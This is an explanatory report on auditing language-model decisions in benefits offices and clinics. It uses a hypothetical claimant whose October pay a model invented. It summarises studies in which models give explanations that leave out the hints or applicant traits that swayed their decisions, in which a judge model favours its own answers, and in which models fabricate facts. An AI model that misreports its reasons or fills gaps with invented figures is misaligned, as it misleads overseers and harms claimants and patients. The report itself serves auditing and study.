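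The evidence that correct suggestions make reviewers less vigilant is mixed. Every radiologist in Dratsch's study saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study can't show how much those suggestions reduced their vigilance. The Los Angeles caseworkers reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't depend significantly on the chatbot's quality. Those who had agreed more often on earlier questions were slightly more likely to agree on the next one. But they spent well under a minute on each of 45 questions, while a caseworker in an office has months to get used to a model.

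The formula assumes that caseworkers make no mistakes when they work alone. If they would get 1 percent of claims wrong without a model, every row in the table would increase by $100, and even the unchecked model would be worth using. The formula also leaves out cases where reviewers overrule a correct draft, which would reduce the value of review.

### What a reviewer needs

Checking takes time that offices may not have planned for. The Los Angeles caseworkers spent a median of 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds without one. When there was a suggestion, they also had to read and evaluate it, so they probably spent less time working out the answer themselves. If a council counts all the time it used to spend on drafting as saved, it leaves no time for review.

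A reviewer also needs the original sources, obtained independently of the model. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. For Ms Lind's claim, the caseworker needs the pay slips themselves, because a summary by the model could repeat the invented October figure.

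The trials did not test what happens when reviewers lack the authority to overrule the advice, because every participant was free to reject it. An office can easily take that freedom away by accident, for instance by requiring a manager's signature for each disagreement or by judging caseworkers on how many files they complete. A caseworker who notices the missing slip may well approve the claim anyway if asking for the slip would mean missing a target.

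Forming a view first gives the reviewer something to compare with the model's answer. It isn't full protection, since the physicians in the CORA study had written down their answers and still gave up some correct ones. It's also unclear whether the order matters much for accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors improved whether the model gave its opinion first or second. But a first view can be simpler for a benefits claim than for a diagnosis. Before opening the model's answer, the caseworker could copy Ms Lind's hospital pay from the slips, one line for each month, and would have nothing to write for October.

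## How decisions made with a language model can be audited

Suppose the caseworker missed the gap, and the council paid Ms Lind on the basis of the invented $1,330 for October. In January the hospital reports that it paid her $1,700 in October, so she didn't qualify. An auditor has to find out where the $1,330 came from, and whether that's possible depends on what the council stored when it made the decision. The council will also want to know how many other claims contain invented figures, and to find out, the auditor has to test the whole system.

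### What the audit record must hold

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that connects technical details, such as data versions and settings, with the people who approved them. The trail covers a model's whole life, starting with pre-training. A single decision needs a much smaller audit record, containing the inputs, sources, model version, output and human changes that somebody would need to reconstruct the decision.

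| Item | What it would settle about Ms Lind's claim |
|---|---|
| The file exactly as the model received it | Whether the October slip was missing, or was on file but never reached the model |
| The retrieved passages, with their dates and versions | Whether the model had the farm-work rule, and whether that version was in force |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether the council asked the model to report missing months or pressed it for a result |
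| The model's version and settings | Which other claims the same set-up handled |
| The complete output | Whether the model or a person supplied the $1,330 |
| Every human change, with a name, a time and a reason | Who approved the figure, and what they altered |

The text that a model receives can differ greatly from the document on file. In 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body, wrote a program that used language models to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) contracts to cancel. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and found that it gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. An auditor who opened the complete contracts could have wrongly assumed that the models had received the full text.

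The council has to store the output because it may not be able to reproduce it. The supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model, and even the same version might give a different October figure on the next run. The council should also store the model's draft separately from the final letter, because an auditor who has only the letter can't tell the model's mistakes from the caseworker's.

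A record is weak evidence if the office can quietly rewrite it after a complaint. A common protection is to store a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. Anyone who later edits the October figure has to recalculate every code from that entry onward. If the council regularly sends the latest code to an outside body, the recalculated codes won't match the ones that body holds.

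### Tracing each claim to its source

Once the auditor has the record, they split the model's output into factual claims and look for the source of each. A claim may come from the file, from a document the council supplied, or from a calculation that the auditor can repeat. If a claim has no source, the model filled a gap in the information, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

| Claim in the output | Source |
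|---|---|
| The hospital paid her $1,310 in August | August slip |
| The hospital paid her $1,350 in September | September slip |
| The $420 for picking apples doesn't count | Council minutes |
| The hospital paid her $1,330 in October | None |
| Her average was $1,330 | Calculated from the three monthly figures, one of which has no source |
| She qualifies | The $1,400 limit and the average |

The last two claims depend on the October figure, so they are no better supported than that figure. If the output had contained only "average income $1,330, pay", the auditor would have had to break down the average to find the problem. It therefore also helps to work from the council's rules and check where the model got each fact they require.

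Statements that something is absent need a source too. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes medical notes that AI drafted from recorded consultations. They included the phrase "no masses found" although nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A doctor reading such a note would think that somebody had checked for them. In Ms Lind's case, the source for "no other income" would need to be a form on which she had stated that she had none.

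An audit needs to check that a source supports the claim as well as that it exists. In earlier tests, some answers were more definite than the passages they cited. Other decisions have no factual basis. ProPublica found a contract where the model marked every field "not found" but still recommended cancellation, on the assumption that the services were administrative. The contract was for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients.

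### Why the model's explanation isn't proof

The model may have explained its answer, for example by writing that it estimated October from the two earlier months. An auditor can check this explanation, and the two slips do average $1,330. But the model also generated the explanation, which can leave out what determined the answer.

Researchers test a model's explanation of its decision by changing one detail in the prompt, then checking whether the decision changed and whether the explanation mentions that detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions the detail if and only if changing it altered the decision.

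*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint's role in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

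The models' explanations were least likely to mention the influence of their own supposed earlier answer, doing so 35.5 percent of the time when the models followed it. If a caseworker reruns a claim with the first result still in the file, the model may repeat that result and give other reasons for it.

The percentages depend on the method. A combination of keyword search and three other judge models gave an overall rate of 82.6 percent, and a rate for Qwen3.5-27B of 98.9 percent instead of 68.3 percent. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, almost twice the 39 percent that Chen and colleagues had found, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. Chen and colleagues' figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25 percent. By any of these measures, though, some models regularly left out what had changed their answer.

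In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 93 percent of the reasoning texts and none of the final answers referred to it. A council that can see the reasoning should therefore store it along with the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence, for example while checking its answer at the end. The objection applies less to *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which looked for any use of a factor as a justification, including paraphrases, and studied decisions much closer to a benefit claim. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often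 when the application indicated a minority religion. When that detail changed the decision, the model cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time. In two applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as too great a concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

Individual steps of reasoning may also matter less than they seem to. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, who removed steps from models' reasoning on multiple-choice medical questions. Only about 10 percent of the steps made a difference on their own. (A step can be important and still be removable if another one repeats it.)

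There is good evidence that explanations are informative all the same. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to classify cases, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer in a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. If A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it, the gain is

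(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Explanations removed between 11 and 37 percent of prediction errors. Raising accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, for example, removes 9 of every 30 errors, or 30 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some information specific to how that model decides. But between 5 and 15 percent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. GPT-5.2, for instance, chose not to swerve a car away from four men towards four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. It did choose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

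An auditor can use an explanation to decide what to test. If the model attributes a refusal to October's pay, the auditor can change the October figure and run the claim again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) treats models' explanations as evidence of their behaviour, but not as a direct view of their reasoning. It adds that some prompts make explanations more convincing to people and less faithful. Asking the model in January why it paid Ms Lind in November is a poor substitute for the record, because the model would be answering a new prompt and, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a request for an explanation may itself affect the decision.

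Most of these tests used models from 2025, and a council can't simply look up how its current model performs on them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found in November that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness differently.

### Training data the auditor can't see

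If the model had wrongly counted the apple-picking money, the auditor might want to know whether its training data included the farm-work rule. Usually only the developer could find out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose, reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about. IBM scored 95, according to Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI, so it is technically possible to disclose much more than the average company does.

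For models whose developers publish all the training data, *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a tool that searches trillions of words of training text for passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the wording from that document, but not that the document caused the answer. If the search finds no match, the model didn't necessarily invent the claim, because it could have learned the same fact in other words.

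Without the training data, an auditor can't establish whether a wrong rule came from an outdated web page, another council's rules or a guess. The auditor also can't rule out that a model did well on a public test because it had seen the questions in training. Asking the model about the rule twenty times without giving it any documents shows only what it tends to answer. The origin of a wrong rule matters less if the council supplies the text of every rule a decision needs and treats any rule without a supplied source as unsupported.

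### Tests of the whole system

A record shows what happened in one case. To learn how the system behaves in general, an auditor can run prepared files through it, using the same prompt, documents and settings the office uses.

An auditor can remove one needed fact from a complete file and check whether the system stops and asks for it. This is hard to do well, because the shortened file may still contain enough information for the decision. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) automatically cut the latter half of the user's last message in medical conversations. When he checked 33 of the shortened prompts, 14 could still be answered, and 7 were requests for rewriting or administrative help, where expressing uncertainty wasn't the right standard. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) found a similar fault in AbstentionBench, one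 of the tests OpenAI used for GPT-5. One part of AbstentionBench strips the introductory text from history questions and labels whatever is left as unanswerable, even if it can still be answered.

For benefit claims, calculating the lowest and highest possible result solves this problem. The auditor should delete the October slip from some files where it could change the outcome and from others where it couldn't. The system should ask for the slip in the first group and decide the claims in the second. The test should measure whether the system stopped to ask, not whether its answer was right. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that models are often right from memory when the evidence is missing. A model can also guess someone's pay correctly by luck.

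An auditor can test whether a fact that shouldn't matter affects a decision by making two copies of a file that differ only in that fact, such as the claimant's name or the style of the covering letter, and comparing the decisions. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this. A language model read 30 sample applications, suggested features that might sway a decision, and wrote paired versions of the applications with and without each feature. The researchers ran up to 2,500 pairs per feature and kept the features that shifted decisions but that the tested model rarely cited. Google's Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often. This is a concern for benefits offices because many claimants don't write formally.

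When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain features, their method found 34 of the 40 planted biases. The method can only find biases involving features that a person or model has suggested. The paired versions must also differ only in the feature being tested, and a quality check discarded 42 percent of the suggested features because the rewriting had changed too much.

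An auditor can run the same file through the model several times to measure how often its decision varies. The auditor needs this rate to interpret the other tests. For example, if the decision changes after the auditor changes the claimant's name, it might have changed even with the original name.

The auditor should compare wrong refusals, wrong payments and delays separately across groups of claimants. A system could decide fruit pickers' claims correctly and still ask them for extra documents twice as often as other claimants.

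### How many cases are enough

Auditors can use prepared files to find the kinds of errors that can occur, but they need a random sample of real decisions to estimate how often those errors happen. Counting appeals isn't enough, because many errors never lead to one.

If the true error rate is *p*, a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, known as the 95 percent upper bound:

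*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With one error in 300 cases, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent. Running 30 claims ten times each doesn't count as 300 cases, because repeating a claim doesn't test the model on other claimants.

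The formula holds only if the checkers catch every error. If they catch only half, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 2 percent even when they find no errors in a sample of 300 decisions. The result also applies only to the system that produced those decisions, so the council needs a new sample after it changes the model or the prompt.

The main weakness of a random sample is that it contains few cases from small groups. If one claim in 30 involves farm work, a sample of 300 will contain about ten of them. Even if all ten decisions are correct, that result is compatible with an error rate of 26 percent, so the auditor still knows little about the group. Getting 300 farm-work claims by random selection would mean checking about 9,000 claims. Searching for farm-work claims and sampling those separately takes far less work.

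### A small audit of the hardship payments

Suppose Ms Lind's council decides 6,000 claims a year with its system, 200 of which involve seasonal farm work. The auditor draws 300 claims at random. Caseworkers who haven't seen the model's output decide each one again from the original documents, and get any missing slips from the employer. At half an hour per claim, this takes one person about a month. The auditor then checks 100 farm-work claims and runs the prepared files, with these invented results:

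| Test | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, outcome | 300 claims | None wrong |
| Random sample, claims traced to sources | 300 claims | 12 contained an invented figure |
| Farm-work claims, outcome | 100 claims | 9 wrong |
| October slip deleted, result uncertain | 40 files | Asked for it in 33, invented a figure in 7 |
| October slip deleted, result already settled | 20 files | Decided 18, asked needlessly in 2 |
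| Identical file run twice | 400 files | Decision changed in 6 |
| Formal or plain covering letter | 400 pairs | Paid only the formal version in 14, only the plain one in 4 |

The council can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of its decisions are wrong, but that could still be almost 60 people a year. In the 12 claims with an invented figure, using the real slip happened not to change the result, so a check of outcomes alone wouldn't have found any of them. At that rate, about 240 claims a year contain an invented figure. In the deletion test, the system also filled the gap in 17.5 percent of the files where it mattered, although with 40 files the true rate could be from about 7 to 33 percent.

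The random sample included ten farm-work claims, all decided correctly. With a true error rate of 9 percent, a sample of ten would contain no errors almost 40 percent of the time. The auditor later found nine errors, and the audit records show that all nine occurred because the search had returned the general rule on earnings but not the minutes. The council can fix this by supplying the minutes with every claim that mentions farm work.

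The result for the covering letters could be due to chance. If style made no difference, each of the 18 changed decisions would be as likely to favour the plain letter as the formal one. Eighteen coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 4 about 3 percent of the time, so the result is some evidence that style matters. But if the auditor had tested ten such changes, at least one would produce a split this uneven by chance about a quarter of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues guard against this by requiring stronger evidence when they test more features. The auditor could repeat the letter test on new files before telling the council that its system favours formal writing.

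### Who grades the answers

A payment decision is easy to grade because the rules give one right result. Grading a paragraph of advice requires judging whether it dealt properly with the missing information, and auditors often use a judge model for this.

Afrasyab tested how much the choice of judge matters. Four models each answered 50 of his shortened medical conversations. An answer passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it was as definite as if nothing were missing. The same four models then judged all 200 answers. The table shows the share of answers that failed.

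| Model that answered | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by the three models from other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% |

GPT-5.5 came second when it judged its own answers and third when others did. Part of the difference arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for that, Afrasyab estimated that it still favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points, though for this model alone that could be chance. The four judges as a group tended to favour their own company's model. Of the 24 ways to pair the four judges with the four models, the true pairing showed the strongest favouritism. This is the clearest result such a small test can give, but it would still occur by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4 percent of the time.

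Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, graded 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or how the model judges had graded them. The two independent clinicians were stricter than most of the model judges. One passed 70 percent of the answers and the other 52 percent, while GPT-5.5 passed 84 percent, Opus 80 percent, Gemini 72 percent and Grok 66 percent. An auditor could therefore have reported a failure rate of 16 percent or 48 percent for the same answers, depending on who graded them.

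Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. All four judges passed 31 of the 50 answers, and the stricter clinician rejected 8 of those. When Afrasyab looked only at clinical questions that actually lacked needed information, the gap between the judges and the majority of the human raters grew from 21 to 29 points, so the badly shortened prompts don't explain the judges' leniency.

The human grades aren't a perfect standard, since the two independent clinicians disagreed about 13 of the 50 answers. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous. With so few answers and one model per company, the percentages won't apply to other systems. But the results are consistent with Mohammadi's pilot, where changing the judge removed the difference between two models.

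An auditor can avoid much of this by designing tests that need little judgement. For example, an ordinary program can check the record to see whether the system asked for the October slip. For advice and explanations, the auditor should use a judge from a different company, have two people grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and publish both sets of results. If the two people often disagree, the council probably hasn't decided what a good answer is.

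### Audits of systems in use

Auditors and journalists have begun to examine deployed systems, but they have mostly used purchasing tests, code and incident reports rather than samples of decisions. An audit in Ontario looked at how the province approved AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into medical notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had sent every vendor the same two simulated recordings. According to the medical evaluators' comments, 9 of the 20 approved systems fabricated content, including referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health in at least one of the notes.

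Supply Ontario approved them anyway. The accuracy of the notes counted for 4 percent of a vendor's score, compared with 30 percent for a presence in Ontario, and a system could score zero on accuracy and still pass.

The Auditor General of Ontario based these findings on the purchasing tests, so they don't show how often the scribes get real patients' notes wrong. Vendors also produced their notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have run the recordings several times before choosing what to submit. Two recordings can be enough to expose a bad scribe, but they are too few to show that one is reliable, because a scribe that fabricates something in one note out of ten would get through both without a fabrication 81 percent of the time. Supply Ontario hadn't asked for the results of any bias tests, so the auditors couldn't tell whether the scribes understood some accents less well than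 others.

Because ProPublica had the code and prompts, it could find the causes of errors as well as the errors themselves. The models were instructed to flag contracts that didn't directly support patient care, but the prompts described such care vaguely, and the models flagged internet service for VA offices. They also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. But code can't show how carefully people checked the results. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, told ProPublica that he knew others would vet his list, and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values.

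The closest example for benefit claims is an automated tool, which may not be a language model, that the VA uses to review veterans' claims faster. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that VA employees blame the tool for mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Employees can describe only the mistakes they notice, so their accounts don't provide an error rate.

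The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) shows how the lack of an audit record can hide a model's mistakes. VA clinical staff use two general-purpose chat tools, mostly to draft notes and summarise patients' care. The inspectors searched the department's patient safety reports, which number about 180,000 a year, and found no mention of AI. But nobody had checked those cases for AI mistakes, the reporting form had no category for AI, and the VA couldn't identify which medical records its staff had written with the tools. The department has agreed to start tracking AI-related incidents, with a target date of April 2027, but this won't help it find mistakes in notes that staff have already filed.

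## The case for and against restricting models to verifiable tasks

An office could give a model only verifiable tasks, whose output somebody can check against a source, a rule or a test before anyone acts on it, because it may never find the model's mistakes after staff have filed them. Whether that's wise depends on how good the checks are, how much they cost, and who would do the tasks the model isn't given.

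### From a recalculation to no check at all

The most reliable checks are those a machine can do. An ordinary program can recalculate Ms Lind's average income and will get the same result every time. Comparing an output with its source is nearly as reliable, if the source is right. Expert judgement is less reliable, because two experts can disagree about the same answer. Some outputs can only be checked against a later outcome, which comes too late for the person concerned, and a few can't be checked at all.

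| Task | Best available check | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging three months' pay | Recalculation by a program | Almost nothing |
| Extracting a date from a long file | Looking at the page it came from | Seconds, if the model gives the page |
| Summarising a file | Comparing the summary with the whole file | Nearly as much as writing it |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | A doctor's judgement, sometimes a test | Up to the cost of a full consultation |
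| Predicting reoffending | What the person does after release | Years of waiting |
| Judging whether a claimant is credible | Usually none | Not applicable |

A further problem with predictions of reoffending is that if a court keeps someone in prison because of one, nobody will find out whether that person would have reoffended. In credibility assessments, a document may later prove that a claimant's story was true, but most stories are never tested this way.

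Using a model for a task saves time only if checking its output takes less time than doing the task. Suppose a caseworker needs 90 minutes to read a 60-page file and 30 minutes to summarise it. If a model writes the summary and gives page numbers, the caseworker might confirm every sentence in 20 minutes, saving 100 minutes. But to be sure that nothing important is missing, the caseworker also has to read the file, which reduces the saving to 10 minutes. Even a date can be hard to check if the file is disorganised, since page 40 may correct what page 12 states.

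### The case for the restriction

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) proposed an early version of the restriction in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*. They argued that people should stop using language models as sources of knowledge in science and education. Instead, users should supply accurate material and have the model convert it into another form, such as turning bullet points into prose or data into code that draws a graph. They call this zero-shot translation, where "zero-shot" means that the user chooses the material and the model has had no special training on it.

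Their example is a summary of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 for one, it wrongly stated that processing personal data requires explicit consent. They then supplied a vetted list of facts adapted from the UK regulator's guidance, and the model correctly presented consent as one of several legal grounds. One pair of prompts to a 2023 model is weak evidence about error rates, but it illustrates the method's advantage, which is that the user can check the list before giving it to the model and then compare the summary with the list.

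Mittelstadt and colleagues worry less about obvious hallucinations than about subtle inaccuracies stated confidently, which can convince even experts. They also concede that a translation can contain false information. A model asked to write code with an obscure software library may call functions that don't exist unless the user supplies the library's documentation. Their later statement that the method "can ensure LLMs tell the truth" is therefore too strong. In Mohammadi's tests, models changed "many" to "all" even when they were given the source text.

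For a benefits office, the main advantage of the restriction may be that staff find gaps in the records before they use the model. A caseworker who has to prepare a vetted list of Ms Lind's monthly pay will notice that October is missing.

Jadad (2025) argues in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most* that models are dependable where people can check the output before acting, as with code, standardised tests and structured data. He considers them less dependable for decisions such as a change of business strategy, where feedback arrives after the money is spent. He takes the first claim as established and focuses on the second kind of task, using long prompts to make seven models challenge his reasoning about three business ventures. He was the only human participant and judged the results himself, without a comparison group, so the paper is more useful as a statement of the argument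 than as evidence for it.

Better evidence for the restriction comes from the failures of the alternatives. Models often fail to detect that a fact is missing, their confidence scores are too unreliable for strict thresholds, and human reviewers overlook plausible fabrications. Checking an answer by recalculating it works even if none of these problems is fixed.

### What a complete check makes possible

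An unreliable model can achieve a lot in mathematics because its work can be checked almost perfectly. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in the field, described the conjecture that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The proof passed a check in Lean, a system in which a small program verifies every step, so mathematicians don't have to trust the model, or even follow its reasoning, to know that the steps are valid.

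The same arrangement would work with a model that usually fails. Let *s* be the share of attempts that succeed and *f* the share of failed attempts that the checker wrongly accepts. The share of accepted answers that are right is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

If *s* is 1 percent and the attempts are independent, the probability that 500 attempts produce at least one valid proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 percent. A checker that never accepts an invalid proof would leave only valid ones. But if it accepted 5 percent of the invalid proofs, about 25 would get through along with about 5 valid ones, and five out of six accepted proofs would be wrong. Generating many answers and keeping those that pass is therefore safe only with a very strict check, which a busy caseworker can't provide.

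Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement expresses the conjecture. A similar limit applies outside mathematics. For Ms Lind's claim, a program could verify that $1,310, $1,350 and $1,330 average $1,330, but not that the hospital paid her the last of those amounts.

### People fill gaps too

If an office doesn't let a model do a task, a person has to do it or it won't get done. People make mistakes too, sometimes far more than their employers realise. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026) gives error rates as high as 15 to 20 percent for radiology reports written under pressure in large Chinese hospitals, although only 3 to 5 percent of those errors pose a tangible risk of harm. Having a second radiologist read the reports is expensive, and even experienced radiologists miss up to 10 percent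 of the subtle errors that matter.

A study in Kenya assessed clinicians and a model on the same cases. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after shorter training than doctors. In 2024 the officers could press a button called AI Consult to have GPT-4o comment on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations. They found a safety concern in 37 percent of the officers' initial notes and a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8 percent of the model's responses.

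The model worked from facts that the officers had gathered by questioning and examining patients, and the officers chose when to consult it, so this result doesn't mean the model is nearly five times as safe. The model also filled gaps, stating in one response that a patient showed no signs of dehydration although the notes didn't mention hydration.

Harmful advice reached the final notes in 58 percent of cases and helpful advice in only 22 percent. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the officer had already written down. This may partly explain the gap, because an officer who changes nothing counts as following such advice, while helpful advice usually requires a change. Follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

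There is little evidence on whether people fill gaps in a case less often than models do. ClinDet-Bench and the study of headache transcripts didn't test any clinicians. In the study that Afane and colleagues cite, adjudicators sought more facts in 87 percent of unemployment claims, which suggests that trained staff ask for missing facts when doing so is part of their job. A fair test would give officials and models the same incomplete files.

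### What waiting costs

Refusing to use a model can also do harm, because people who can do the work without it may be scarce. For example, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of US states have no specialist centre for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease that can cause sudden death in young adults. It also reports that about 60 percent of US patients with the disease are undiagnosed.

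One study tested whether a model could help general cardiologists assess patients with a suspected inherited heart muscle disease. Nine cardiologists worked from the past records of 107 patients. Two assessed each patient separately, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, and one without. Specialists then graded the assessments without knowing which ones had been assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 24.3 percent of the unassisted assessments and 13.1 percent of the assisted ones. Important content was missing from 37.4 percent and 17.8 percent, respectively.

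Much of AMIE's advice was judgement, so nobody could have verified it line by line against a source. In 6.5 percent of cases the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant, such as a heart wall abnormality that wasn't in any of the scan reports. But they had the reports and the original scans, and when one of them questioned AMIE about the abnormality, it withdrew the finding. The trial used old records, so it can't show whether patients would have lived longer. Several of the researchers work for Google.

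Delay also does harm in a benefits office. The 98 percent threshold for refusing a claim assumed that a deferral costs only $200 of staff time. If a week without money does Ms Lind a further $300 worth of harm, the threshold falls to 95 percent. A rule that counts only staff time therefore understates the cost of deferring. However, a lower threshold does not justify inventing her October pay, and a provisional payment would shorten her wait without requiring a guess.

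### The model as a second reader

A model used as a second reader checks work that a person has already done and points out possible mistakes. If it raises a false alarm, the person loses a minute or two. If it misses a mistake, the person is no worse off than without it, provided they didn't take less care because the model would check their work.

Penda rebuilt AI Consult along these lines in January 2025. The new version ran in the background and checked the notes at each stage of a visit. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for advice that the officer could ignore, and a red alert that the officer had to acknowledge. Penda wrote the instructions so that missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, would trigger a red alert, which could send the officer back to the patient to get them.

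Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the officers in each clinic access to the tool, which left 57 officers with it and 49 without it in the study. A panel of 108 physicians graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The published reductions imply roughly these error rates for the main study period of seven weeks:

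| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history and examining the patient | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The largest improvement was in collecting facts, which is encouraging for anyone worried about case gaps. But the physicians who graded the care saw only the notes, and the tool prompted officers to write more. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the gain may reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. The graders also agreed only modestly about what counted as an error. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, selected the graders and took part in the analysis.

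The benefit took effort to obtain. Officers largely ignored the red alerts in the first month, when treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached them and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. Visits also took longer in the AI group, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other group. After eight days, 3.8 percent of the patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, which could also be due to chance.

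*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of whether patients did better when clinicians had AI Consult. From April to July 2025, 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics worked with or without the tool. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose officers didn't.

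After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The raw odds were higher with the tool, probably because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. In absolute terms, the trial is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

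The notes improved again. Reviewers had 74 percent higher odds of judging the diagnosis appropriate when the officer had the tool, and 71 percent higher odds for the treatment plan. They rated 92 percent of 1,000 red alerts mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed only a fifth of the alerts in full. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may have weakened its effect. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could learn from each other. Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths to the tool, but detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

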